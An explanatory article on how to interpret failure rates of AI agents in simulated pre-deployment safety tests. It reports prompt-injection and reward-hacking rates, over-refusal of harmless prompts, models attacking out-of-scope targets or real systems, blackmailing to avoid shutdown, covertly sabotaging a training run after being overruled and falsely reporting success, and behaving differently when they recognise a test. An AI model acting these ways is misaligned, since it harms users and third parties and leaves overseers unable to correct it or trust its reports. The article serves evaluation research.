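# Interpreting failure rates of tool-using AI agents in simulated high-stakes tests before deployment

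## What a failure rate in a simulated test measures

A tool-using agent is an AI model that acts through software, such as by sending email, browsing the web, running terminal commands or paying bills. An agent's mistakes, such as a wrong payment, can take effect before anyone reviews them, whereas a person decides whether to act on a chatbot's answer. Developers therefore test agents before release in simulated environments, where tool calls have no real effect because they run in an isolated copy of the system or because another AI model generates the tools' replies. Even after safety training and with safeguards on, agents rarely complete these tests without a failure, and developers usually report the remaining failures as a percentage.

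### Twelve bad runs out of 400

Suppose a company has built an office agent that can read and send mail, edit files on a shared drive and pay invoices. Its testers write 40 test scenarios, each with an instruction, a set of tools and a starting state. In one scenario, the agent is told to pay this month's open invoices, and the inbox contains a message, apparently from a supplier, with a new bank account number.

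The agent attempts each of the 40 scenarios ten times, because a language model's output can vary even when the starting point is identical. Each complete attempt, including all its actions, is called a run, so there are 400 runs. Few testers want to read 400 long transcripts, so a second AI model, the judge, reads every run and labels it safe or unsafe. It labels 12 runs unsafe. The judge will mislabel some safe runs as unsafe and some unsafe runs as safe, but assume for now that all 400 labels are correct.

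Twelve in 400 is 3%, and this is the agent's residual failure rate: the share of runs marked unsafe that remains after training and safeguards have done their work. It is an average. Let p₁ be the share of unsafe runs in scenario 1, p₂ the share in scenario 2 and so on, and let w₁, w₂ and the rest be the weights that the testers give to the scenarios, adding up to 1. Then the rate is

R = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₄₀p₄₀

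With ten runs per scenario and equal weights, every w is 1/40 and R is 12/400. The testers chose the scenarios and weights before the agent ran, and other testers choose differently. For one of its agent tests, Reflection, the company behind the open-weight model Beam, calculated a rate for each scenario, averaged those rates within each category of harm (fraud, privacy and so on), and then averaged across the categories (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

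An unsafe run is also different from an unsuccessful one. The office agent fails at its task but does little damage if it leaves every invoice unpaid, whereas paying them all, including the one with the fraudster's account number, completes the task and loses the company money. Reflection graded safety and task completion separately in its tests of indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. (NIST, the US standards institute, also calls this agent hijacking.) On one test set, the attack succeeded in 1.2% of runs with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and 3.1% with Beam, but with no attack, Nemotron completed only 60.8% of the users' tasks, compared with 87.6% for Beam. On a second test set, Nemotron completed only 21.7%. In a footnote, Reflection attributes Nemotron's low attack rate partly to its "not acting at all".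 The failure rate is hard to interpret without the completion rate, because an agent that never does anything has a failure rate of zero.

### Three readings of 3%

The weakest claim that the office agent's result supports is that the behaviour can occur. A single unsafe run is enough to show this, however contrived the scenario, provided that someone reads the transcript and confirms that the behaviour occurred. The total number of runs hardly matters.

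A company might instead use the 3% as a score for comparing versions of the agent. If last month's version failed in 9% of runs on the same 40 scenarios, with the same tools and the same judge, the new version does better under the stress those scenarios create. Harsh scenarios help with this comparison, because versions that never fail can't be ranked. Anthropic writes on its Alignment Science Blog that its own tests of this kind target difficult or high-stakes simulated situations, not ordinary use. But the score depends on the scenarios as well as the agent. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) reports that the same four models cheated on 78–100% of the tasks in one coding benchmark, whose tasks have no honest solution, and on at most 2% in another, so neither figure is a general cheating rate for those models.

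The most ambitious reading takes 3% as an estimate of how often the agent will misbehave once people use it. Of the three, only this one needs scenarios that turn up in the test in the proportions in which they turn up at work. The quantity of interest has the same form as R, but its weights come from the deployment distribution, the mix of tasks and situations that the agent meets in real use:

F = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + …

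where q₁ is the share of real jobs that look like situation 1, and the sum runs over everything the agent might meet. R estimates F if the testers' weights match the real shares, and if the agent behaves in the test as it would outside it, which it may not do if it recognises the test.

The difference can be large. Suppose ten of the office agent's 12 unsafe runs come from a scenario in which it tidies a shared folder and deletes the only copy of some contracts, and the other two come from the scenario with the supplier's email. The agent fails every time in the first scenario and one time in five in the second. If the first situation arises in one real job in 5,000 and the second in one in 1,000, and nothing else goes wrong, then F is 0.0002 × 1 + 0.001 × 0.2, or 0.04%. At a firm that uses the agent mainly for filing, where one job in five is that kind of clean-up, F is above 20%, even though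 the test result is 3% in both cases.

Reflection's report contains both kinds of sample for one behaviour, the refusal of harmless requests. On harmless prompts that people had written for a safety test, close to topics such as fraud or self-harm, Beam failed to comply 18.5% of the time. On 100,000 prompts drawn at random from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, it refused 2.3% and steered away from another 1.1%. The same judge model classified both sets. Although real, the WildChat prompts are only a proxy for what Beam's users will type, since Reflection kept only English, single-message prompts and toxic ones had already been removed from the collection.

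Most tests of agents resemble the first set. Anthropic cautions against reading too much into the frequency estimates from one of its own audits, because the search deliberately looked for interesting failures and the resulting scenarios often contain details tailored to the models under study. It adds that what a striking transcript implies about risk in real use depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise there.

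Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a rate from actual work rather than a simulation. Monitoring inside the company caught Mythos 5.1 getting around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launching helper agents with the checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This rate reflects a real mix of tasks, but the tasks are those of Anthropic's staff, and the count includes only what the monitoring caught. It is also not comparable to the office agent's 3%, because a completion is a single model output, and an agent can produce hundreds in one job.

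### What the percentage counts

If the office agent makes an average of 25 tool calls per run, the test contains 10,000 actions. If each of the 12 unsafe runs contains one bad call, the same behaviour has a failure rate of 0.12% per action and 3% per run.

A run can go wrong more than once. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 agent runs for reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a loophole without doing the task as intended. It found reward hacking in 314 runs (69%) but counted 419 episodes, because 80 of those runs contained more than one.

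Whole runs also give an agent more chances to fail than single decisions. When Reflection placed Beam at a fixed point in a job where the next step was harmful, Beam took that step 0.0% of the time. When a simulated malicious user could message it for up to 15 turns, Beam complied in 14.5% of cases. Measuring whole runs explains only part of this gap, since the longer test also applied more pressure and counted a run as harmful even if Beam took one step towards the goal and then refused.

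Testers can also count failures by scenario, but then they have to state how many runs they allow for each one. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k runs fails is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance that all k fail is pᵏ. For p = 3% and k = 10, the chance of at least one failure is about 26%, and the chance that all ten runs fail is practically zero. This calculation assumes every scenario carries the same small risk. The table compares it with the case of the deleted contracts and the supplier's email.

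| What the testers count | Same small chance in every scenario | One scenario fails 10 of 10, another 2 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs | 12 of 400 (3%) | 12 of 400 (3%) |
| Scenarios with at least one unsafe run in ten | 10 or 11 of 40 (about 26%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Scenarios unsafe in every one of ten runs | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

The overall failure rate doesn't distinguish these two agents, but a list of results by scenario immediately shows the difference. The agents call for different responses. The one on the right has one reliable defect, and without that scenario its rate would be 2 in 390, or 0.5%. The one on the left fails occasionally across the scenarios, so it has no single defect to repair.

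Published results often look more like the right-hand column. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examines the records of AI agents doing research tasks. Its automated check for reward hacking flagged most runs on one task, while no agent hacked in any run on another.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for an older Anthropic model on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The most likely explanation for the shortfall is that the model is weak in some places and strong in others, so repeating attacks where it is strong adds little.

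The appropriate unit depends on who can retry. An attacker who can send a hundred emails needs only one to work, so the chance of at least one success in k attempts describes his prospects better than the success rate per email. The Beam report gives both figures for attacks by an automated system that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. In several domains, including prompt injection, single attempts rarely worked, but a persistent search could succeed in most scenarios.

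The "every one of k" rule instead counts only failures that somebody can reproduce on demand. Gray Swan used it in a public challenge that required an attack to succeed in all of several test cases, and about seven percent of submissions did. A developer can also apply the rule to safe behavior, passing an agent on a scenario only if it stays safe in all ten runs. The office agent whose failures are spread evenly would then pass about 74% of its scenarios, and the one with two bad scenarios would pass 95%.

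### Two figures from Gray Swan's tracker

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks for comparing AI models from different developers. iAfrica, drawing on TechCrunch, picked out two of the best results. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a reward-hacking rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and attackers using prompt injection compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. These rates measure different behaviours in different units, so the gap between them doesn't show that Astra is about three times as safe.

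Gray Swan's own announcement only roughly supports the first figure. Gray Swan (2026) gives the lowest reward-hacking rates as "between 0.7% and 9.5%" and lists five OpenAI and Anthropic models, including "GPT6-Astra" but not GPT-6.2 Astra. Its lowest rate is also slightly below the 0.8% that the press reported as the best. The announcement gives no percentage for prompt injection, so the 2.3% comes from the press reports.

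The Beam report describes Gray Swan's reward-hacking benchmark, presumably the same benchmark or an earlier edition. The agent gets a task that it can complete honestly or by crossing a declared line, such as shipping insecure code or leaving the authorised scope of a security test. The benchmark counts episodes, each of which is one run. The 0.8% can't be a share of scenarios, because there are 25 scenarios and each is 4% of the total. It would fit the agent crossing the line in one of 125 runs, with five runs per scenario. But the 4.1% that iAfrica gives for two Anthropic models doesn't correspond to a whole number of runs out of 125, so either the number of runs varies or Gray Swan weights them.

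Beam's results show that such an average can hide large differences between situations. Beam never left the permitted scope in five episodes of a hacking exercise that it could solve within that scope, but it did so in four out of five when leaving was the only way to finish. It adopted an insecure fix from an internal forum in 6 of 44 episodes. Over the eight situations that the report lists, Beam's failure rate was 22% (17 of 79 episodes). Weighting the eight situations equally raises the rate to 29%, because the forum situation, with its 44 episodes, no longer dominates.

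The prompt-injection figure is an "at least once in k" count. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes it as the probability of compromise across 15 different attacks. Fakti.bg left out the 15 and called Argon's 2.3% an attack success rate, which makes the model look considerably weaker than it is. If the attacks were independent, 2.3% within 15 would mean about 0.16% per attack, and the 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the worst model in the press reports, would mean about 17%. The true rates per attack are probably somewhat higher, for the same reason that Opus 4.5's curve flattened. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports both rates for two newer models: 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 for Claude Opus 5, a tenfold increase, and 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8, an elevenfold increase.

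A failure rate also depends on what counts as a successful attack. According to Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, an attack in the public competition behind its prompt-injection work counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also hid it from the user. In that competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2%. That is nearly the office agent's figure, but here it is the share of attempts that succeeded when people competed for prize money to make the agents fail. If the tracker keeps the competition's rule, the 2.3% excludes cases where an agent forwards a customer list to an attacker and mentions it in its closing summary.

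## How the test environment and scenarios shape the rate

The office agent's 3% failure rate depended largely on choices its testers made before the first run. They chose which dangers to include, worded the instructions, filled the simulated mailbox and decided which outcomes to call unsafe. Another team could test the same agent, make defensible choices at every step and report 0.3% or 30%.

### Building a scenario

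A scenario starts from a hazard, a harm that the agent could do with the tools it will have. In the scenario with the supplier's email, the hazard is payment fraud. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) compares its own benchmark with OS-Harm, a set of 150 desktop tasks that covers misuse by the user, prompt injection and damaging mistakes. An agent that resists fraudsters may still delete the wrong folder, so the failure rate depends on which hazards the test includes.

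The instruction has to allow the agent to make a mistake. "Pay this month's open invoices" does this because it doesn't mention bank details. If the testers add "and phone the supplier about any new account number", they are testing whether the agent follows a rule it has just read, and will probably see fewer failures.

The tools must make the harm possible, but they should also offer a safe way to finish the task. If the office agent can't contact the supplier or ask its user, it can only pay the suspicious invoice or leave it unpaid. The starting state also matters. A mailbox containing one invoice and one strange email makes the trap easy to spot, whereas in a real mailbox the agent might find three versions of the supplier's details. *ShellBench* tasks have a median of 188 files. *ClawForge* (2026), which tests agents on command-line work with conflicting records, observes that most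 interactive benchmarks start from a clean state.

The failure rate depends on how far an agent must go before evaluators count a run as unsafe. They might count it when the agent prepares a fraudulent payment, when it submits one that the bank rejects, or only when money is lost. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave a coding agent strategies distilled from its own earlier work and then asked it for harmful programs. With these strategies, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that ended in a successful harmful program rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The failure rate is then 45.6% if every non-refusal counts as a failure, and 20.6% if only working harmful code does.

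Each failure needs a separate severity label. The office agent's testers might use grade 1 for a nuisance, such as a misfiled draft, grade 2 for damage that takes money or work to repair, and grade 3 for permanent damage. Deleting the only copy of the contracts would be grade 3, and paying the fraudster would be grade 2 or 3, depending on whether the bank can recall the money. Without these labels, a new version of the agent that misfiles ten fewer drafts but makes two more irrecoverable payments would look like an improvement. The testers also choose the stakes, and can turn a $400 invoice into a $400,000 one, which changes the grade even if the agent does the same thing.

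### Where the tools' replies come from

The most literal approach is to run real software on an isolated machine. The office agent would get a working mail server full of invented mail. *SafeClawBench* runs 436 adversarial tasks in a replica of a real agent platform, with marked credentials planted in it. *WildClawBench* runs each of its 60 tasks in a separate container (a sealed-off software environment) and adds the grading scripts only after the agent has finished, so the agent can't find the answers there. Real software accurately reproduces permissions, error messages and the consequences of commands, but it is much worse at representing an organisation, where colleagues notice odd behaviour and suppliers call to complain.

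A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced models, shows how such omissions can raise or lower the rate. The institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with hardened Windows systems, and instructed models to take control of its research domain. The test measures capability, so the rate counts successful attacks, not lapses in behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

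Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists how the test differed from a real network. Three differences made the attack easier: nobody was watching for intruders, one Windows protection was off because it worked badly on the virtual machines, and the models' own safeguards were off. But the network also had no real users and none of the forgotten accounts and old machines that often help intruders, which probably made the attack harder. Nobody knows how far these effects offset each other. The deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

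Testers who can't build the system they need can have a language model generate the tools' responses. Simulating a bank or a power station this way takes little more work than simulating a mailbox. AISI used this method to study whether models would sabotage safety research. According to AI Tech Connect, Claude Sonnet 4.6 simulated the tool responses in 270 scenarios, using eight real research codebases rewritten to look like internal Anthropic projects.

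The drawback is that the simulator may be inconsistent. Suppose the office agent deletes the folder of contracts and the simulator, three calls later, lists the folder as if it were still there. The judge may conclude that nothing happened, which lowers the measured rate. The simulator can also confirm a transfer that a real bank would have blocked, which raises the rate of completed harm but does not change the rate of attempts. An implausible reply may also reveal to the agent that it is being tested, which could raise or lower the rate.

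A third method is to keep the simulated world in a database and compare its final state with the expected one. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench works this way, as does WorkBench, which checks 690 workplace requests against five databases. For the office agent, a few lines of code could search the payments table for the fraudster's account number. This check takes little compute, gives the same result every time and doesn't require a judge.

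Comparing the final database with an expected state catches only actions that change the database. An agent passes even if it reads the payroll without permission or quotes a confidential file in its closing message, so the measured failure rate is too low. The rate can also be too high if the expected state is so narrow that a harmless extra calendar reminder counts as a failure. AppWorld, a benchmark with nine simulated everyday apps, is designed to fail agents for changes that nobody requested, which is sensible only if its designers have anticipated every legitimate way of doing a task.

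Testers can look in more places to catch some of the failures they would otherwise miss. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted unique marker strings in credential files, then searched for them in the agent's reply, the files it wrote and the log of its tool calls. An agent can keep a password out of its reply and still expose it in a log, so checking only the reply would have undercounted leaks.

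### ShellBench's 15.7%

To measure safety in ordinary errands, Koc and colleagues started with 10,456,576 requests that users of personal AI assistants had agreed to share. They grouped similar requests and kept 233 of the largest groups as scenario material. Developers then built 100 tasks containing emails, receipts, calendars and chat logs, and sometimes phishing messages or outdated information. Two senior reviewers had to approve each task independently.

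A judge model grades ninety of the tasks against a rubric of short pass-or-fail criteria, and code grades the other ten. Some criteria cover correctness, and others whether the agent avoided a harmful or prohibited step. In one task, a private calendar entry helps the agent choose a clinic appointment, but the agent fails if it discloses the entry in its reply.

The researchers ran 12 models in five harnesses (the software through which a model reads files and takes action), at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts each. One model didn't run in one of the harnesses, which left 53,100 runs. The agent failed a safety criterion in 15.7% of them. GPT-6 Astra did so least often, in 9.4% of its runs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro most often, in 24.4%. Of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, 2,589 (9.9%) still failed on safety, so a user who checks only for correctness will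 miss many safety failures.

Ten criteria account for 39% of all failures on safety criteria, and they differ greatly in kind, so the results don't show that assistants do harm in one errand out of six. In a task about freight bills, 214 of 531 runs recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment, which could cost somebody money. In another task, 422 of 531 runs failed a criterion that required the plan to keep a child's school pickup covered, but an answer also failed if it didn't mention the pickup. The researchers judge that six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in the tasks chosen for public release work like this, and so partly measure completeness.

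An idle agent would therefore fail several safety criteria in *ShellBench*, though it would never fail the office agent's test. This affects the comparison of models. Gemini 4 Carbon failed on safety 11.1 percentage points more often than GPT-6 Astra overall, but only 6.8 points more often among runs in which the agent left any files behind.

A double payment and a missing line in a plan also count equally toward the 15.7%. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled measure of harm and that a binary label is too coarse to capture real consequences. In a blinded check, human annotators confirmed only 10 of 17 safety failures that the judge had marked. The tasks come from real requests, but each counts for one hundredth of the total, however common the request is. The result is therefore more useful for comparing models on the same tasks than for forecasting harm.

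### Selecting for failure

Testers often keep the scenarios in which agents fail and drop the rest. This can raise the rate enormously. Suppose the office agent's testers draft 1,000 situations. In 990 of them the agent fails once in a thousand runs, and in the other ten it fails half the time. Its average failure rate is about 0.6%. The testers now run each situation three times and keep those with at least one failure. If pᵢ is the failure rate in situation i and there are k trial runs, a situation survives with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, and the expected rate among the survivors is approximately

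Σ pᵢ[1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ] / Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

With these numbers, about 12 situations survive and the rate among them is 37%. The agent hasn't changed.

In their study of office assistants with memory, Al-Tawaha and colleagues drew one set of harmless inputs at random and a second set from inputs that had produced a violation in a pilot run. Violations became more frequent in both sets as the assistants' memory filled up, but the absolute rates were lower in the random set. The researchers warn that rates from the selected set don't show how common violations are in deployment.

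Selecting the attacks affects the failure rate in the same way as selecting the situations. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes a 2025 competition, organised by Gray Swan, in which people made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models across 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 succeeded, or about 3.4%. The organisers then curated a benchmark from the results. On a subset of that benchmark, a single attempt succeeded 20–60% of the time, depending on the model.

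### Pressure and permission

*PropensityBench*, which the data company Scale AI, the University of Maryland and others published in November 2025, tests agents under pressure. It has 5,874 tasks in biosecurity, chemical security, cybersecurity and self-proliferation (an agent copying itself to new systems). Each task offers a safe tool that consistently returns errors and a harmful tool with an explicit warning about the consequences of using it. The pressure comes in 12 escalating messages about such things as deadlines, money or the agent's own preservation.

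*Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) reports that models chose the harmful path 18.6% of the time on average without pressure and 46.9% with it. On the same benchmark, the rate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 2.2% to 10.5% under maximum pressure, and to 40.3%, about 18 times the starting rate, when the testers also gave the harmful tool an innocuous name.

Sehwag and Siegel infer that many models avoid alarming words and don't reason deeply about consequences. The effect of tool names supports this, but part of that effect may be confusion. One renaming changed "use_fake_data" to "use_synthetic_data", and synthetic data has many legitimate uses. Their comparison of the 46.9% rate with the near-zero rate that deployment requires is much weaker. The 46.9% applies to situations in which the safe tool is broken, a dangerous tool is available and a series of messages urges the agent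 on, and these may be rare in real use. The models are also from 2025 and no longer current.

### Harness, memory and time

An agent is a model plus the software around it, called the harness, so a test result describes the combination. In *ShellBench*, the choice of harness made little difference to safety. It explained 4.7% of the variation between combinations, while the choice of model explained 75.5%. The share of runs with a safety failure was 3.0 percentage points higher in Claude Code, the worst harness, than in Codex, the best, and the gap shrank to 0.5 points among runs that left files.

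Memory can greatly change an agent's failure rate. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues studied refused almost all harmful requests at first, but only slightly more than half once testers added a summary of past strategies to its memory, with no change to the underlying model. Since testers usually start each run with an empty memory, they may underestimate the failure rate of an agent that has been deployed in the same office for six months.

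An increase in an agent's violations over time doesn't by itself show that its accumulated memory is the cause. Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave an email assistant 1,867 messages from one Enron mailbox, covering the period before the energy company's collapse. Violations accumulated, but they also accumulated for an assistant with no memory, because the mail had become more frequent and more sensitive. The researchers had to ask the same questions at different stages of memory to separate the effect of memory from the effect of the changing mail.

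Limits on time and computing power also affect the rate. AISI has found that raising an agent's computing limit changes its measured capability. In Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so a 24-hour limit would have turned more than half of its successes into failures. A short limit also hides any unsafe act that requires many steps. In a benchmark like *ShellBench*, however, a short limit might raise the rate of safety failures, because an agent that runs out of time leaves an incomplete answer, which can fail a safety criterion.

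### The UK institute's test of GPT-6 Astra

Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI tested whether it would attack unauthorised targets in simulated security tests with a stated scope. The hazard was a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker compromises software that others rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

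The institute measured these rates after switching off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters OpenAI built to block this kind of activity. The sandbox had no internet access, and the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. Such a summary may encourage a model to try something more drastic.

Astra also often asked for permission, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor could have refused, so the automated reply probably raised Astra's rate. The reply can't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's 6.3% rate, because that model never asked for permission.

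Loose instructions explain much of the model's behaviour, but not all of it. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that the attacks became much rarer but didn't disappear when the institute added one sentence to the user's message: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The model's justifications fit this too, since it sometimes reasoned that nobody had explicitly forbidden the attack, and at other times that the attack was harmless or the only route left.

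The researchers ran the clarified version on the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often left the scope in early testing, so the fair comparison is with the original wording's result on those ten scenarios, not the overall 29.2%.

The 29.2% rate does not estimate how often customers will see such attacks from the released product, because that product has the classifiers and most customers don't ask it to run security tests with tempting targets just outside the scope. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation. A model that suspects it is in a simulation might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because nothing seems to be at stake.

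The result is still relevant to the product because the underlying model sometimes takes this step unasked, and it did so more often than its predecessors under the institute's conditions. Protection in use therefore depends heavily on the classifiers, and also on sandboxing and monitoring, which the institute thinks could become less reliable as models improve. The institute also considers it possible that Astra would attempt the behaviour outside a simulation.

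In OpenAI's own tests, the two models ranked the other way round. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes figures from the launch announcement in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI also states that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. These results and AISI's can both be correct because they come from different scenarios. Astra may respect a boundary in the situations OpenAI tested and cross it in those AISI built. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its account of the model's safety tests, OpenAI added a caution, which applies to the 0% result, that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

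### When the simulated target was real

All these rates come from tests that are assumed to be harmless. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during its cybersecurity evaluations. A misconfiguration had left a third party's test environment connected to the open internet, according to Help Net Security.

AISI also had an incident that month, when it found that agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in ten of 122 runs of a cyber evaluation. It catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created a GitHub account and tried to win over the maintainer of a real open-source project. According to the institute's technical paper, which Willison quotes, the attempts were unsuccessful and caused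 no known harm, but it is unclear how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

These ten runs are 8.2% of the 122 total. If only completed attacks count, the rate is zero, although the institute treated the episode as a security incident. The 17 actions by Mythos 5 can't be converted into a failure rate without knowing how many of the 122 runs were its own.

Testers can reasonably exclude runs in a faulty environment when the fault has nothing to do with the agent's conduct, as when an infrastructure problem cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's runs in Zero Energy. Excluding runs is a bad idea when the fault came to light because the agent attacked somebody, since that would remove some of the worst behaviour from the count and lower the rate.

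When a test run reaches a real system, whether it counts against the agent should depend on what the agent had been told and could see. If the instructions authorise an attack on an invented company, and the invented web address turns out to belong to a real firm, an agent that attacks it has followed its instructions and the testers are at fault. An agent that attacks a firm it was not authorised to attack has failed, whether or not the firm exists. If the agent itself breaks out of the isolated test environment, as OpenAI's agents did before they breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the escape is also a failure and should be counted along with whatever follows.

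It makes sense to record the agent's conduct separately from the consequences. The conduct label counts toward the failure rate, and it should be the same whether the victim was real or simulated, if the agent had the same information. Actual harm belongs in an incident record with its own severity grade, because the grade testers gave the simulated loss no longer applies.

A misconfiguration can also change what a test measures, even when it causes no harm. In Zero Energy, a router fault let the models reach protected internal services from the start, although they were supposed to break into the outer machines first. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs still count, but they measure what it can do once it is partly inside a network. Mathur reports that AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

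## Whether behaviour in the test predicts behaviour in use

Even in a test environment with no faults, the office agent's 3% can differ from its failure rate at work, because the mix of jobs differs and because the agent may recognise a test. To separate the two errors, let tᵢ be its failure rate in situation i under test, and pᵢ its failure rate in that situation at work. With the weights wᵢ and the real shares qᵢ as before, the test result R differs from the rate in use F by

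R − F = Σ (wᵢ − qᵢ)tᵢ + Σ qᵢ(tᵢ − pᵢ)

The first sum is the error from the mix of jobs, which is usually positive when testers pick hard scenarios. The second is the error from changed behaviour, which can be positive or negative. The two errors may therefore partly cancel, and the failure rate measured in a test can even be correct by accident.

### Why recognition can raise or lower the rate

Evaluation awareness is an agent's recognition, stated or not, that it is in a test. It could make behaviour better or worse, as with GPT-6 Astra in AISI's simulated attacks, and *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes both effects. The office agent might take the supplier's email for a phishing drill and query the new account number, which it would not do at a real firm. Or it might decide that the supplier, the bank and the money are invented, and pay the invoice to finish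 the task.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* suggests that recognising a test could remind a model of its ethical principles, so the model may behave better without intending to deceive. This would lower its failure rate in the test just as deliberate deception would.

Suppose the office agent recognised a test in 300 of its 400 runs. If three of the 12 unsafe runs are among those 300 and nine are among the other 100, the agent fails 1% of the time when it recognises the test and 9% when it doesn't. If 11 are among the 300 and one is among the other 100, those rates are 3.7% and 1%. The agent would rarely suspect a test at work, so an overall failure rate of 3% in the test could mean a rate of about 9% or about 1% in the same scenarios at work. This assumes that the two groups of runs are otherwise alike. They may not be, since a crude trap is both easy to recognise as a test and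 easy to avoid.

### Detecting recognition

The easiest way to look for test awareness is to search the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. Reflection used a judge model to do this for Beam. On most of the safety tests, Beam's reasoning contained such remarks about as often as it did on prompts from real use. The exception was the jailbreak test, in which users try to talk a model out of its rules. Beam's reasoning there sometimes mentioned that the user was attempting a jailbreak, which Reflection thinks may help Beam resist.

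Reflection acknowledges in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that a model can notice a test without mentioning it, so a low count of such mentions is weak evidence that the model rarely notices. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats these counts as a lower bound for this reason and because outside researchers can read only part of the reasoning of most commercial models.

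Asking a model directly gives something closer to an upper bound on how well it can tell tests from real use. Li and colleagues collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. A model read each transcript and answered up to five questions, such as whether the requester seemed to have a genuine need. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. They then calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

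The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top, and the newest model did best in each commercial family. A model that can't tell a test from real use when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. But this inference depends on the models answering honestly, which nobody has verified, and models released since may be better at telling the difference.

A model may also recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a compliance gap above 1%. The compliance gap is the difference between how often a model complies with requests when it believes it is being observed and how often it complies when it believes it is not.

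### Whether recognition changes conduct

The best-known evidence that behaviour in the test predicts behaviour in use comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment. Models worked as agents at invented companies, and some blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. The blogger thezvi, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, quotes the finding that Claude blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test.

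The model blackmailed more than eight times as often when it called the scenario real as when it called it a test. But the researchers didn't control which it concluded, and something in its reasoning may have led it both to blackmail and to call the scenario real. The models tested are also old now, and Anthropic has since reported much less misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests.

When Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes, the model often remarked that it was in a test. Anthropic assumed that the model had also noticed in the runs where it said nothing. It chose not to publish the full results because it didn't trust them to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind.

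*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), includes an example that points weakly the other way. The researchers put models in charge of a fictional training run at an AI company after the model had objected to the experiment and been overruled. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, in one case by replacing the data the experiment depended on with zeros and then reporting success. It voiced suspicion of a test in 12 runs and sabotaged seven of them (58%), compared with four of the eight in which it voiced none (50%). With one fewer sabotaged run among the 12, the rates would have been equal. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected a test more often than any other model and was almost the only one to sabotage covertly, and the researchers can't rule out that the two are connected.

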